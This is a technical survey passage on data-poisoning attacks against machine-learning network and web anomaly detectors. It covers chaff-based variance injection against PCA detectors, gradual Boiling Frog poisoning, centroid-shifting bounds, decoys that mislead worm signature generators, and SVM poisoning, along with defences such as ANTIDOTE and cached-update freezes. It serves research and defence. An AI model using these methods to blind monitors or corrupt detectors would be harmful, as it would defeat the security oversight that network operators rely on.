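Take a network with two links, A and B. Each has a variance of 100, so its volume typically strays about 10 units from its average. Their covariance is 80, which means that they mostly rise and fall together. For a direction with a share a of link A and b of link B, where a² + b² = 1, the variance is

100a² + 160ab + 100b².

This is largest, at 180, when a and b are equal. The detector treats only that direction as normal, and the variance at right angles to it is only 20. For simplicity, let the threshold be three standard deviations of this leftover traffic, or 3 × √20 ≈ 13.

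A flood on a path that uses only link B now pushes B to 60 units above its average, while A stays at its average. The detector attributes 30 units on each link to the normal daily pattern. That leaves −30 on A and +30 on B, a residual of length about 42, and the detector raises an alert.

Before the next training, the attacker sends junk traffic, known as chaff, along the same path. He sends 35 units in a random half of the intervals and nothing in the others. This adds about 300 to the variance of link B and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the formula becomes 100a² + 160ab + 400b². Its maximum is now 420, where b is four times a. The normal direction has turned towards link B, so a flood on link B looks much more like ordinary variation.

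| | Clean training week | Poisoned training week |
|---|---|---|
| Normal direction (A : B) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 |
| Residual left by a flood of 60 units | 42 | 15 |
| Alert threshold | 13 | 27 |
| Largest flood that raises no alert | 19 | 111 |

The threshold has doubled because the leftover variance has risen from 20 to 80. The flood's residual has also shrunk so much that it would only just have exceeded the old threshold. A steady stream of 35 units would have had neither effect, because it would have raised link B's average, which the detector subtracts, without changing the variance.

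### The 2008 results

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested poisoning a PCA-based detector on traffic from Abilene, which then had 12 sites and 15 two-way connections between them. Counting each direction separately and adding an entry and an exit link for every site gives 54 virtual links. A week of data contained 2,016 five-minute measurements of each link. The detector kept four principal components.

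The attacker in the experiment controls one site. He adds chaff for a week along the path he intends to flood, the detector trains on that week's traffic, and he launches the flood the week after. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. Chaff that raised the average traffic on the poisoned links by 4% doubled the miss rate to 8%, and chaff that raised traffic by 10% increased it to 24%.

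These percentages measure added traffic volume, whereas a poisoning rate usually measures the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Chaff alters existing rows of the matrix, and an attacker who adds 10% to the volume may have altered half of the rows or more.

Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more components did not help against the poisoning, probably because PCA ranks directions by variance and the attacker's chaff adds variance. An extra component gives the chaff another chance to enter the normal subspace and removes a direction in which a flood could have left a residual. In the two-link network, keeping both directions would leave no residual, so the detector would never raise an alert.

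### What the attacker knows

The same group published a longer study, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the next year. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes the experiments in detail. The experiments used Abilene traffic from 2004, mainly from two consecutive weeks in August on which the unpoisoned detector had done especially well. Abilene's 12 sites make 144 paths, counting those that start and end at the same site. The researchers simulated a flood on every path in every five-minute interval of the test week, about 290,000 floods in all.

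The experiments compared three attackers. The first knows nothing about the network and adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. The second can see the current volume on the link where his traffic enters, perhaps because he has compromised a router or intercepted its reports. He adds chaff only when that link is busy, and adds more the busier it is. The third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but it shows roughly how effective variance injection can be.

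The detector missed 3.67% of floods on clean data, but 28% when the attacker who watched his own link raised average traffic by 10%. With the same increase in traffic, the uninformed attacker caused fewer misses and the all-knowing attacker caused more. In his thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein gives the increase in missed floods as sevenfold, compared with sixfold in 2008. The two studies were separate evaluations, so the rise from 24% in 2008 to 28% doesn't mean that the attack improved.

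An attacker who knows when the link is busy can add more variance with equally variable chaff. If the link's traffic has a standard deviation of 10 and the chaff has one of 5, chaff sent at random times gives a total variance of 100 + 25 = 125. If the chaff rises and falls exactly with the traffic, the standard deviations add instead, and the variance is (10 + 5)² = 225. The synchronized chaff adds 125 to the variance, five times the 25 that the random chaff adds.

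For the all-knowing attacker, the researchers wrote the task as an optimisation problem of finding the chaff, within a fixed total, that would let the largest possible flood pass undetected. They couldn't solve it exactly, so they solved a simplified version. The solution put all the chaff on the path the attacker meant to flood, rather than on a huge path that shares its links and dominates the normal subspace. An attacker who controls a single site can do the same, so he differs from the all-knowing attacker mainly in having less information. This result is bad for the defender, but it rests on a simplifying assumption about the traffic that Nelson acknowledges does not hold in practice.

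Poisoning also made previously safe paths vulnerable. Nelson measured how much the residual grows for each unit of flood traffic on a path. In the two-link example, this figure falls from 0.71 to 0.24. On clean Abilene data, it was above 1 for 99% of paths. It can exceed 1 because a flood adds its volume to every link it crosses, and paths crossed 4.5 links on average. Only the two paths between Chicago and Los Angeles were very vulnerable, so an attacker without poisoning would have needed a victim at the end of one of them.

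The operator could not fix the problem by moving the threshold either. The researchers compared the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms at every possible threshold. With moderate amounts of chaff, the detector's performance was close to random guessing.

### Poisoning a little more each week

The experiments assumed that operators retrain the detector every week. In what the group called the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Before retraining, the operator deletes everything the detector flagged in that week's traffic. But the detector was trained on the previous week's traffic, which the attacker had already poisoned. Each week it classifies slightly more chaff as normal, and the normal subspace slowly turns towards the chosen path.

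In the 2008 experiments, increasing the volume by 5% each week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks, twice the miss rate of the single-week 10% attack. The later experiments compared weekly growth factors from 1.01 to 1.15. Growth of 5% or 15% raised the miss rate substantially within a few weeks, while 1% or 2% took many weeks but was harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper from 2009, describes this trade-off as favourable to the attacker, who needs much less chaff but only moderately more time. However, he must know well in advance whom he wants to attack. Nelson's examples are a flood timed for an election or the Super Bowl. A limit on the attacker's share of the traffic would also restrict how far he could get.

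### ANTIDOTE

ANTIDOTE, the defence the group proposed in 2009, keeps the detector's structure but replaces the statistics that chaff can distort. Variance is easy to distort because it squares each value's distance from the mean, so a few extreme values dominate it. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the values' distances from their own median.

Suppose a link carries 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 104 units in seven intervals. The standard deviation is 2.6. The distances from the median of 100 are 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 2. If an attacker adds 50 units to each of the two busiest intervals, the standard deviation rises to 26.5. The median is still 100, the distances are now 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 52 and 54, and the MAD is still 2.

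An attacker must control half of the values to push the median absolute deviation (MAD) as high as he likes, and no measure of spread tolerates more. Here that half is counted in time intervals, not bytes, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who sends a little chaff nearly all the time, although he also finds it harder to create large swings.

ANTIDOTE chooses the directions with the largest MAD rather than the largest variance, and centres the data on a kind of median instead of the mean. Ordinary PCA has an exact solution that a computer finds quickly, and Lakhina and colleagues needed less than two seconds on a laptop. Maximising the MAD has no such quick, exact solution, so ANTIDOTE uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, to search for an approximate one. PCA-GRID starts with one direction, tries a range of angles between that direction and each link's axis, keeps the best and repeats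 with a narrower range. After finding a direction, it removes that direction from the data and looks for the next.

ANTIDOTE also needed a new threshold. The original formula assumes that residuals follow a bell curve, but the researchers found more large residuals than a bell curve allows. With the directions from PCA-GRID, the formula set the threshold so low that it would have flagged too much normal traffic. The researchers instead used the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The threshold that leaves one value in 1,000 above it is 3.1 standard deviations above the centre for a bell curve and 4.4 for a Laplace distribution. ANTIDOTE estimates the centre and spread from the median and the MAD of the squared residuals, so chaff has little influence on them either.

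On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE had slightly more misses and false alarms than the original detector, a loss that Nelson calls insignificant. Under chaff that raised traffic by 10%, its trade-off between misses and false alarms worsened slightly, while the original detector's worsened much more. It also rejected more of the poisoned training data and protected nearly all of the 144 paths. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues still recommended the same defence ten years later in *Integrity Attack Case Study* (2019). The evidence is good but limited to one network and to attackers who were trying to increase variance. An attacker who knew that the detector used the MAD would presumably design the chaff differently.

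### A detector that was hard to tune anyway

Ringberg, Soule and colleagues reported in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), the year before the first poisoning results, that the Lakhina detector was difficult to use even without an attack. They ran it on a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network, and checked its alerts by hand. Instead of traffic volumes, they used measures of how widely addresses and ports were spread.

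The results depended heavily on the number of components. With Geant's traffic grouped by the router where it entered, between 3.1% and 15.8% of alerts were false when two to six components were used. With the same traffic grouped by incoming link, going from six components to eight raised the share from 9.2% to 31.6%. Lakhina and colleagues' rule for choosing the number was to stop at the first component in which the traffic strays more than three standard deviations from its mean. On one of the Abilene datasets, this rule kept no components.

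Ringberg and colleagues also found a case close to accidental poisoning. A brief but drastic event on Geant in November 2005 added so much variance that one of the leading components absorbed it, and the detector largely missed it. They suggested filtering out large anomalies before training. That would help with accidents, but the Boiling Frog attack keeps each week's chaff small so that such a filter will miss it.

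Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, attributed much of the trouble with PCA to the way it treats each interval as unrelated to the one before, even though traffic at noon helps predict traffic at 12:15. They used a version that compared 28 measures from a single link of a Swiss network. When it caught 90% of the anomalies, its false alarm rate was 49%. After they removed the daily and weekly patterns from the data, it caught more than 95% with a false alarm rate of 22%, which still produces far too many alarms for an analyst to check.

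The poisoning experiments therefore started from an optimistic miss rate of about 4%. That figure comes from large simulated floods and, in the 2009 study, also from weeks that suited the detector. Many operators would have started from a higher rate. Brauckhoff and colleagues proposed a replacement for PCA that takes the order of the intervals into account, and Nelson listed the replacement's resistance to poisoning as a question for future work.

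## Poisoning a web-traffic detector that updates itself: the Kloft and Laskov bounds

In the Abilene experiments, the operators retrained their detector once a week. A detector can also update itself after every request it accepts, which lets an attacker shift it in much smaller steps, thousands of times a day. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how far an attacker can shift one simple detector of this kind, first by proof and then on recorded web traffic. They thought proofs were necessary because an experiment covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and an attacker could use others.

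### A centre and a radius

The detector checks requests arriving at a web server. It turns each request into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of far more than three dimensions, and stores the mean of past requests (the centroid, or centre) and a radius. A request farther from the centre than the radius raises an alert, so the normal region is a sphere.

The numbers come from the request's bytes. A request that begins "GET /index" contains the three-byte sequences "GET", "ET ", "T /" and so on, and every possible sequence has its own dimension. There are 256³ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, but a typical request contains only a few hundred. An exploit is input that makes a vulnerable program run the attacker's code. It tends to contain byte sequences that ordinary requests lack, so it usually lies outside the sphere. The detector has to read the contents of requests,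 so it must be placed where the traffic is not encrypted.

If a new request falls inside the sphere, the detector adds it to the data and recalculates the centre. If it falls outside, the detector raises an alert and does not train on it. The radius never changes. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at some alerts, and a radius that adjusted itself would give the attacker a second parameter to poison.

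The attacker can send requests but can't alter or delete what the detector has stored. Kloft and Laskov assume that he knows the algorithm and the current position of the centre. Knowing the centre is a fairly realistic assumption, because anyone who can watch the server's traffic can calculate nearly the same mean. The attacker aims to move the sphere until it contains his exploit. If the exploit lies 1.18 radii from the centre, the centre has to move 0.18 radii towards it. Kloft and Laskov measure this movement as the relative displacement, which is the distance the centre has moved in the direction of the exploit, divided by the radius.

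### What a longer memory costs the attacker

The attacker's best request lies on the line from the centre to the exploit, exactly one radius out. The detector would reject anything farther away, and anything nearer would move the centre less. The sphere moves with its centre, so the next request can be slightly closer to the exploit.

Suppose first that the detector keeps everything, starting with n harmless requests. The first poisoned request is one of n + 1, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i poisoned requests, the displacement is

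1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, this means that a displacement of D radii takes at least n × (e^D − 1) requests, a number that grows exponentially with distance. Nelson and Joseph, two members of the Berkeley group behind the Abilene work, had reached a similarly reassuring result in 2006.

Now suppose that the detector keeps a fixed window of n requests, so that something old has to go whenever something new comes in. In the simplest version, it removes one request's worth of the current average:

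new centre = old centre + (request − old centre) / n.

Each poisoned request now moves the centre by 1/n radii, however many came before it, so i poisoned requests move it by i/n radii. The table shows the effect of this difference for n = 1,000.

| Displacement wanted | Poisoned requests, unlimited memory | Poisoned requests, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
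| 3 radii | about 19,086 | 3,000 |

The gap is very large for distant targets but almost disappears for near ones. Every exploit that Kloft and Laskov later tested required moving the detector's center by less than a fifth of its radius, so giving the detector unlimited memory would have made the attacker's job only slightly harder.

Kloft and Laskov also looked at other ways of choosing which request to delete. Deleting a random request gives the same displacement on average, and deleting the oldest gives a similar one. Deleting the stored request most similar to the new one should preserve the variety in the window. In simulations with two dimensions, this slowed the attacker to roughly the pace of unlimited memory, but with 100 dimensions the attacker moved faster than under the simple averaging rule.

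This is because a poisoned request replaces its nearest neighbour under this rule, so each step can be only about as long as the gaps between stored requests. Kloft and Laskov estimate the typical gap as n^(−1/d) of the sphere's radius, where n is the number of stored requests and d is the number of dimensions. For 100 stored requests, that is 0.1 of the radius in two dimensions and about 0.95 in 100 dimensions. Web requests have many dimensions, which helps the attacker by allowing long steps. Capturing 99% of the variation in a sample of 1,000 requests took about 250 dimensions.

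### Why detectors discard old data anyway

Unlimited memory slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in traffic as much as it slows an attack. Suppose a company redesigns its website after the detector has stored a million requests. Even if the detector accepts all of the next 100,000 requests, they move the centre only about 9% of the way to the new average. Kloft and Laskov think that keeping every request largely defeats the purpose of a detector that updates itself.

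In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009), Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues compared a model built once with models that kept learning and dropped their oldest data, using traffic to a server that hosted students' home pages. Over 500 hours, about three weeks, the alert rates hardly differed. They then switched to traffic from the same server recorded months apart from the first batch. Alert rates rose for both at first, but the updating models soon fell back below 1% while the fixed model stayed at about 7% of all traffic, a rate that makes a detector useless by the base-rate argument.

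On that server, then, keeping a few weeks of requests would have done no harm, but keeping many months of them might have. This supports Kloft and Laskov's suggested compromise of a large, fixed window. With 100,000 stored requests instead of 1,000, an attacker needs 300,000 poisoned requests instead of 3,000 to move the centre by three radii.

### A ceiling for an attacker with part of the traffic

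These figures are for a detector trained only on the attacker's requests. A working server also receives legitimate requests, which move the centre back towards its starting point.

Let v be the attacker's share of the requests and D the current displacement. A poisoned request moves the centre 1/n radii towards the exploit. An honest request lies, on average, at the original centre, so it moves the centre D/n radii back. The expected change with each new request is therefore

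(v − (1 − v) × D) / n.

The backward pull grows with D, and the two forces balance when D = v/(1 − v). The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii with 5% of the traffic, one radius with 50%, and three radii with 75%. This guarantee is much stronger than the logarithmic bound, because unlimited memory alone only delays a patient attacker.

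The ceiling doesn't depend on the length of the window, but the length does affect how long the attacker needs to get close to the ceiling. The displacement in any single attack also varies around the expected value, and this variation shrinks as the window grows.

The proof also needs several assumptions:

- the detector starts from clean data and uses the averaging rule
- each new request has the same chance v of being poisoned, independently of the others
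- honest requests come independently from one fixed distribution, whose mean is the original centre, and none lies more than a radius from it
- the detector accepts every honest request, even after the centre has moved

Of these assumptions, the fixed distribution is the most problematic, because the detector discards old data to keep up with changes in honest traffic. If that traffic drifts towards the exploit, the attacker only has to cover the remaining distance. The attacker's share of traffic is also unlikely to stay constant on a real server. Someone who sends requests at a steady rate may supply 5% of a day's traffic but far more at four in the morning, and a short window could fill up with overnight traffic.

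Similar guarantees now exist for some other learners. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate worst-case limits on what an attacker can achieve by watching a model as it learns and adapting each poisoned example to its current state. One of their cases is estimating a mean with a constant learning rate, which is the same update as the averaging rule when the rate is 1/n. They describe earlier guarantees as covering only attackers who poison a dataset once, before training, although Kloft and Laskov had already covered an adaptive attacker for this detector. Bose and colleagues require poisoned examples to stay within a fixed distance of the true mean, so shifting the estimate doesn't let the attacker place later examples farther away. Their method also works for linear classifiers. On pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned,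 none of the attacks they tried exceeded the calculated limit. They left deep learning for future work.

### The test on real web requests

For their experiments, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests, averaging 489 bytes, over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 of these at random as the harmless set. The 69 attack instances came from Metasploit, a toolkit that security staff use to test their own defences, and fell into 20 classes, one per exploit. Kloft and Laskov adjusted the attacks to look like the institute's traffic in other respects, such as the web addresses.

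Without poisoning, the detector scored 0.987 out of a possible 1 on a measure of detection at false positive rates below 1%.

In the first poisoning test, the attacker controlled all the training traffic. The detector had a window of 250 requests and deleted the stored request most similar to each new one. To get an exploit accepted, the attacker had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, depending on the exploit. The centre moved at about half the speed that i/n predicts, mainly because often no valid request has the exact feature values of the ideal poisoned point. Kloft and Laskov therefore used approximations, which tended to be longer than normal requests and so easier for an operator to notice.

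For an attacker with only part of the traffic, the ceiling gives a critical share. Solving D = v/(1 − v) for v gives

v = D / (1 + D).

The 20 classes needed displacements of 0.058 to 0.179 radii, which correspond to critical shares of about 5.5% to 15%. Fifteen classes had critical shares between 13% and 15%, and the other five were below 10%.

Kloft and Laskov checked the prediction by simulating the attack for the hardest case, an exploit for the WebDAV component of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. The exploit needs a displacement of about 0.18 radii, so its critical share is 15.2%.

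| Attacker's share of traffic | Ceiling on expected displacement | Did the exploit get through? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | No |
| 10% | 0.111 | No |
| 14% | 0.163 | No |
| 16% | 0.190 | Yes |

The easiest case was an exploit for the WebAdmin program, with a critical share of 5.5%. The attack failed when the attacker had 4.5% of the traffic and succeeded at 6%. The bound is surprisingly accurate given how many simplifying assumptions it rests on, but the simulation drew its honest requests from a fixed pool, which guaranteed that the most doubtful assumption held.

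An attacker whose share of the traffic is only just above the critical share makes slow progress. With a window of 1,000 and 16% of the traffic, the expected displacement reaches 0.18 after about 3,450 requests, about 550 of them the attacker's. An attacker who controlled all the traffic would need 180 requests to reach the same displacement.

The amount of traffic an attacker must add to reach 5.5% or 15% depends on how busy the site is. Kloft and Laskov thought it could be impractically large for a highly visible site. But the institute received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have needed to add about 840 to 2,600 a day, or at most two a minute, which almost anyone could do. The attacker also chooses the exploit, so the relevant figure for a given server is the lowest critical share among the exploits that would work on it.

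### Holding data back and freezing the updates

Limiting the attacker's share is a passive defence, because a server can't easily control how much of its traffic is hostile. Kloft and Laskov's active defence uses the false positives that the attack causes, which the defender can count. As the centre moves towards the exploit, some legitimate requests on the opposite side fall outside the sphere. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attack speeds up.

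The defender holds new requests in a cache, for example for 24 hours, to estimate the false positive rate before the detector trains on them. If the rate is below a set limit, the update goes ahead. Otherwise, the defender stops the updates and goes back to a version of the detector known to be safe.

With a limit of α on the false positive rate, Kloft and Laskov could drop the assumption that the detector accepts every honest request. They needed a new one, that honest requests spread symmetrically around the centre in the direction of the attack. The ceiling becomes

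(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With a limit of 0.5%, the ceiling for an attacker who controls 14% of the traffic rises only slightly, from 0.163 to 0.169, which is still below the 0.18 that the WebDAV exploit needs.

If α is too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep the updates switched off nearly all the time, and if it is too high, an attack can pass unnoticed. Kloft and Laskov started with a radius that gave a false positive rate of 0.1%, ran the WebDAV attack with different shares of the traffic, and recorded the highest false positive rate in each case. They then set α to 0.5%. They measured the false positive rate on 500 held-out requests, where 0.5% is two and a half requests, so the estimate is rough. A busy server could produce a much better estimate within hours.

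The delay alone would not be enough. If a detector replaces its whole window once a day and an attacker controls 16% of each day's requests, he can move the centre by 0.16 radii on the first day. On the second, his requests can start from the new centre, which increases the displacement to 0.16 × 1.16 = 0.186 radii, enough for the WebDAV exploit. The defence depends on someone checking the false positives before each update.

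That check is harder on a live server than in the experiment, because counting false positives requires knowing which rejected requests were harmless. Kloft and Laskov had a clean held-out sample, but such a sample goes out of date as traffic changes. After a site redesign, a detector that correctly follows the new traffic will start rejecting the old-style requests in the sample, and the freeze will stop it from adapting when it needs to. An attacker might also provoke a freeze to leave the detector outdated. Kloft and Laskov didn't report a run in which the freeze stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, so the evidence for it is mostly mathematical.

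### Voting among models of short time slices

Another defence cleans the training data before the detector learns from it. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed this in *Casting out Demons* (2008) for detectors that inspect packet payloads. Their method assumes that most attacks are brief. If a defender divides a long traffic recording into short slices and trains a separate small model on each, a brief attack will contaminate only a few models, and the rest can outvote them.

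They collected 500 hours of traffic from three servers. They split the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each, which gave them 100 models. Each model classified every packet in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal. They removed packets for which the share of "abnormal" votes was above a threshold and trained the final detector on the rest. They tested the detector on the last 100 hours.

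They tried this with two detectors. Anagram records which byte sequences occur in normal traffic, and Payl models how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length. Kloft and Laskov regard both as special cases of the centroid detector that use other measures of distance. The recordings contained real attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums. Without cleaning, Anagram learned these attacks as normal and caught none of them in the test. With cleaning, it caught all of them on all three servers, with false positive rates from 0.10% to 0.34%. Payl improved less. On the busiest server, for example, its detection rate rose from 0% to 77%, but its false positive rate also rose from 0.8% to 6.6%.

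Even Anagram's false positive rate of 0.10% gives an analyst about 775 false alarms to check on the busiest server, whose test data held about 775,000 packets, 99 of them attacks. Precision there is about 11%. Anagram's 100% detection rate depends on a slice length and a voting threshold that Cretu and colleagues chose because they worked best. When the same group later automated both choices, detection on that server was 93%.

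The cleaning method is vulnerable to prolonged attacks. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet in every slice and in the data they were cleaning, detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They used a threshold of 0.35, at which a packet stays in the training data if at least 65 of 100 equally weighted models accept it. With three-hour slices, an attacker has to be present for about eight days out of twelve and a half.

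However, he needs very little traffic during that time. Anagram checks whether a byte sequence has occurred, so a few packets per slice can be enough. The centroid detector is almost the opposite, since an attacker with a tiny share of the traffic fails there however long he continues. Voting protects well against a large burst of attack traffic but poorly against a small amount that persists. It does make persistence harder in one way, because the attack must keep repeating the same bytes. Cretu and colleagues also tried shellcode (code that an exploit runs on its target) that changed its bytes each time, with 20 variants in every slice. The models still rejected all 100 new variants in the data being cleaned.

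The length of the detector's memory also affects how long an attack takes. The 2009 version keeps 25 small models, covering about 75 hours, and updates itself by replacing the oldest with a new one. With the same threshold of 0.35, an attacker would need to contaminate 17 slices, which takes about two days instead of eight. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a legitimate change from a long attack that slowly contaminates most of the models. Kloft and Laskov add that an attacker who knows the existing models can design packets that all of them accept and use these to poison the next one.

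To counter long campaigns, Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites share their models of abnormal traffic. An attack that has become normal at one site is probably still abnormal at others, so the first site can use their models to remove it. When they poisoned only one of the three servers, sharing models raised detection from about half back to 100%. The quick method, which deletes the shared byte sequences from the poisoned model, took under half a minute but at least roughly doubled the false positive rate, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be normal at another. Filtering the original packets and retraining avoided this increase but took 11 to 33 minutes. To get around this defence, an attacker would have to poison all the sites at the same time, or join the group and submit a model that marks other people's legitimate traffic as abnormal. Cretu and colleagues recognised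 the second possibility but did not solve it.

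## Support vector machines, decision trees and neural networks trained on corrupted data

The backbone detector and the web-request detector were trained without labels, but classifiers that sort traffic into "attack" and "harmless" learn from labelled examples. An attacker can often feed them false examples without access to the labelling process, because a program assigns the labels and the attacker can send traffic that it will mislabel.

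### Decoys in a pool of worm traffic

A worm is a program that copies itself from one vulnerable machine to the next. In the mid-2000s, several research groups built systems that generated signatures for new worms automatically, because worms spread faster than analysts could study them. One of these systems, Polygraph, was designed for polymorphic worms, which change most of their bytes with every copy but must keep a few the same for the exploit to work. Polygraph looked for these fixed bytes by searching for byte strings, called tokens, that were common in a pool of suspicious flows and rare in a pool of innocuous ones.

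A cruder detector, such as a honeynet, filled the suspicious pool. A honeynet is a group of bait machines with no legitimate users, so any incoming traffic counts as suspicious. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues pointed out in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006) that such a detector judges traffic by its sender and destination. In their attack, a decoy flow accompanies every copy of the worm to the same machine. The decoy exploits nothing, but the detector wrongly labels it suspicious and adds it to the pool along with the worm.

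Polygraph could generate three types of signature. A conjunction signature matches a flow that contains every token in a set, and a token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to be in order. A Bayes signature gives each token a score and matches if the total exceeds a threshold. Polygraph's designers expected some innocent flows in the suspicious pool, so the program grouped flows that shared distinctive strings before generating conjunction and token-subsequence signatures. The attack exploits this grouping by making each decoy share random strings with its own worm copy. These strings are more distinctive than the few bytes that all the copies share, so Polygraph tends to pair each copy with its decoy, and the signature leaves out the bytes that the exploit needs.

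The decoys aimed at Polygraph's Bayes signatures carried fragments of strings that occur in roughly 5% to 20% of ordinary web requests. Polygraph learned to treat these fragments as signs of a worm. An ordinary request containing the whole string then matched many fragments at once and could score higher than the worm. In one test with one decoy per worm copy, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of the innocuous flows, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

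Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a suspicious pool that was 80% noise. Perdisci and colleagues found that much less deliberate noise was enough to defeat it. They tried two sets of strings and counted an attack as successful only if it made all three types of signature useless.

| | One decoy per worm copy (50% noise) | Two decoys per worm copy (67% noise) |
|---|---|---|
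| First set of strings, 45 runs | 44.4% successful | 62.2% successful |
| Second set of strings, 20 runs | 20% successful | 85% successful |

Each run used only five worm copies and a reimplementation of Polygraph, because the original code was not public. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust robustness figures based on random errors.

Perdisci and colleagues considered filtering out the strings that decoys might use, but an attacker has too many strings to choose from. Counting each byte of a flow towards only one token would weaken the attack on Bayes signatures without ruling it out. They concluded that the labelling had to improve, using sensors on both machines and networks to check what the traffic does.

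### Correct labels and misleading examples

Polygraph's designers agreed that better labelling would keep out the decoys. A program can monitor a server as it runs and label a flow as a worm only if the flow takes control of the server. This slows the server too much for everyday use, but it can supply training examples. However, Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that an attacker could mislead their own system even if every label was right.

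The worm copies in this attack carry extra tokens that have nothing to do with the exploit. A conjunction signature includes every token that all the samples so far have in common. Suppose there are α extra tokens and each copy carries each of them with probability p. After s samples, about α × pˢ extra tokens are still common to all of them and end up in the signature. A new copy escapes unless it happens to carry them all, so the false negative rate is

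1 − p^(α × pˢ).

With 400 extra tokens and p = 0.995, the signature still contains about 242 of them after the learner has seen 100 samples, and it misses 70% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues ran the attack on the conjunction learner and got error rates close to those calculated from the formula. In another version, every copy starts with all 400 tokens, and the worm drops one whenever an updated signature appears. The signature then misses every new copy until the learner has seen 400 samples.

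They also modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with 1,000 monitored addresses and signatures that reached every machine instantly. Without the extra tokens, Polygraph needed five samples, and the worm infected about 0.5% of the machines. Dropping tokens one by one raised this to 33%, and random tokens to 30.5%. Real signatures take time to distribute, so a real defence would probably have done worse.

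Conjunction signatures are unusually fragile because a single missing token prevents a match. Hamsa, a later system, stopped adding tokens once the signature caused few enough false positives. It missed 5% of copies of the worm, while Polygraph missed 70% under the same conditions.

An attacker could also poison the innocuous pool. Polygraph's designers had suggested filling it with old traffic, recorded before anyone was likely to know about the vulnerability that a new worm exploits. This keeps the worm's bytes out of the pool, but Newsome and colleagues noted that a patient attacker could plant harmless strings in ordinary traffic before he had an exploit. He could later put the same strings in his worm, so that a Bayes signature would confuse the worm with ordinary traffic. A defender who treats old recordings as trusted data has the same problem.

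### How a few points move a margin

Training a support vector machine involves balancing the losses of all the training rows against each other, so a corrupted row has more influence the farther it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. For example, suppose a classifier with one scaled feature is trained on ten attacks with a value of +1 and ten harmless flows with a value of −1. A weight of 1 and a constant of 0 separate the classes with no loss.

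An attacker now adds one row with the label "harmless" and a value of 25. Under the old boundary, its score is 25 and its hinge loss is 26. With a weight of 0 for the feature and a constant of −1, the poisoned row and the ten harmless flows would have no loss, and the ten attacks would have a loss of 2 each, for a total of 20. Ignoring the margin term, this fits the data better, so the SVM labels everything "harmless". If the defender caps scaled values at 3, the poisoned row's loss under the old boundary is 4, and the boundary stays where it was.

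Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), looked for the single most harmful point to add. This is an optimisation problem on two levels. On the lower level, the defender fits the SVM by minimising its loss on the training data, poisoned point included. On the upper level, the attacker moves the point x to do as much damage as possible on a separate set of validation rows:

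maximise over x: sum over the validation rows of max(0, 1 − y × scoreₓ),

where scoreₓ is the score from the SVM trained with x in its data. The label of x is fixed in advance.

Every move of x changes the SVM, so trying all possible positions would take far too long. Biggio and colleagues instead calculated which direction would increase the validation loss fastest. They could do this because the solution changes smoothly when x moves slightly, as long as no training row enters or leaves the margin. Their program starts from a real example with its label flipped, takes a small step in the calculated direction, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss barely increases.

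"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012) tested its attack on images of handwritten digits, in pairs such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs shown in detail, adding one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping an image's label without altering the image did much less harm. The altered images looked like blends of the two digits, for example a 7 whose lower stroke had straightened until it resembled a 1. Adding more poisoned images raised the error further, although results varied a lot between runs.

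The image experiment by Biggio and colleagues doesn't show how many flows an attacker would need to poison a network detector. One image in about 100 is already a poisoning rate of 1%, and most detectors train on far more than 100 rows. The attacker also knew the training data and controlled the label of the poisoned point, which Biggio and colleagues call an important practical limitation. They also left open how to produce real data with the chosen feature values, which is harder for network traffic than for images.

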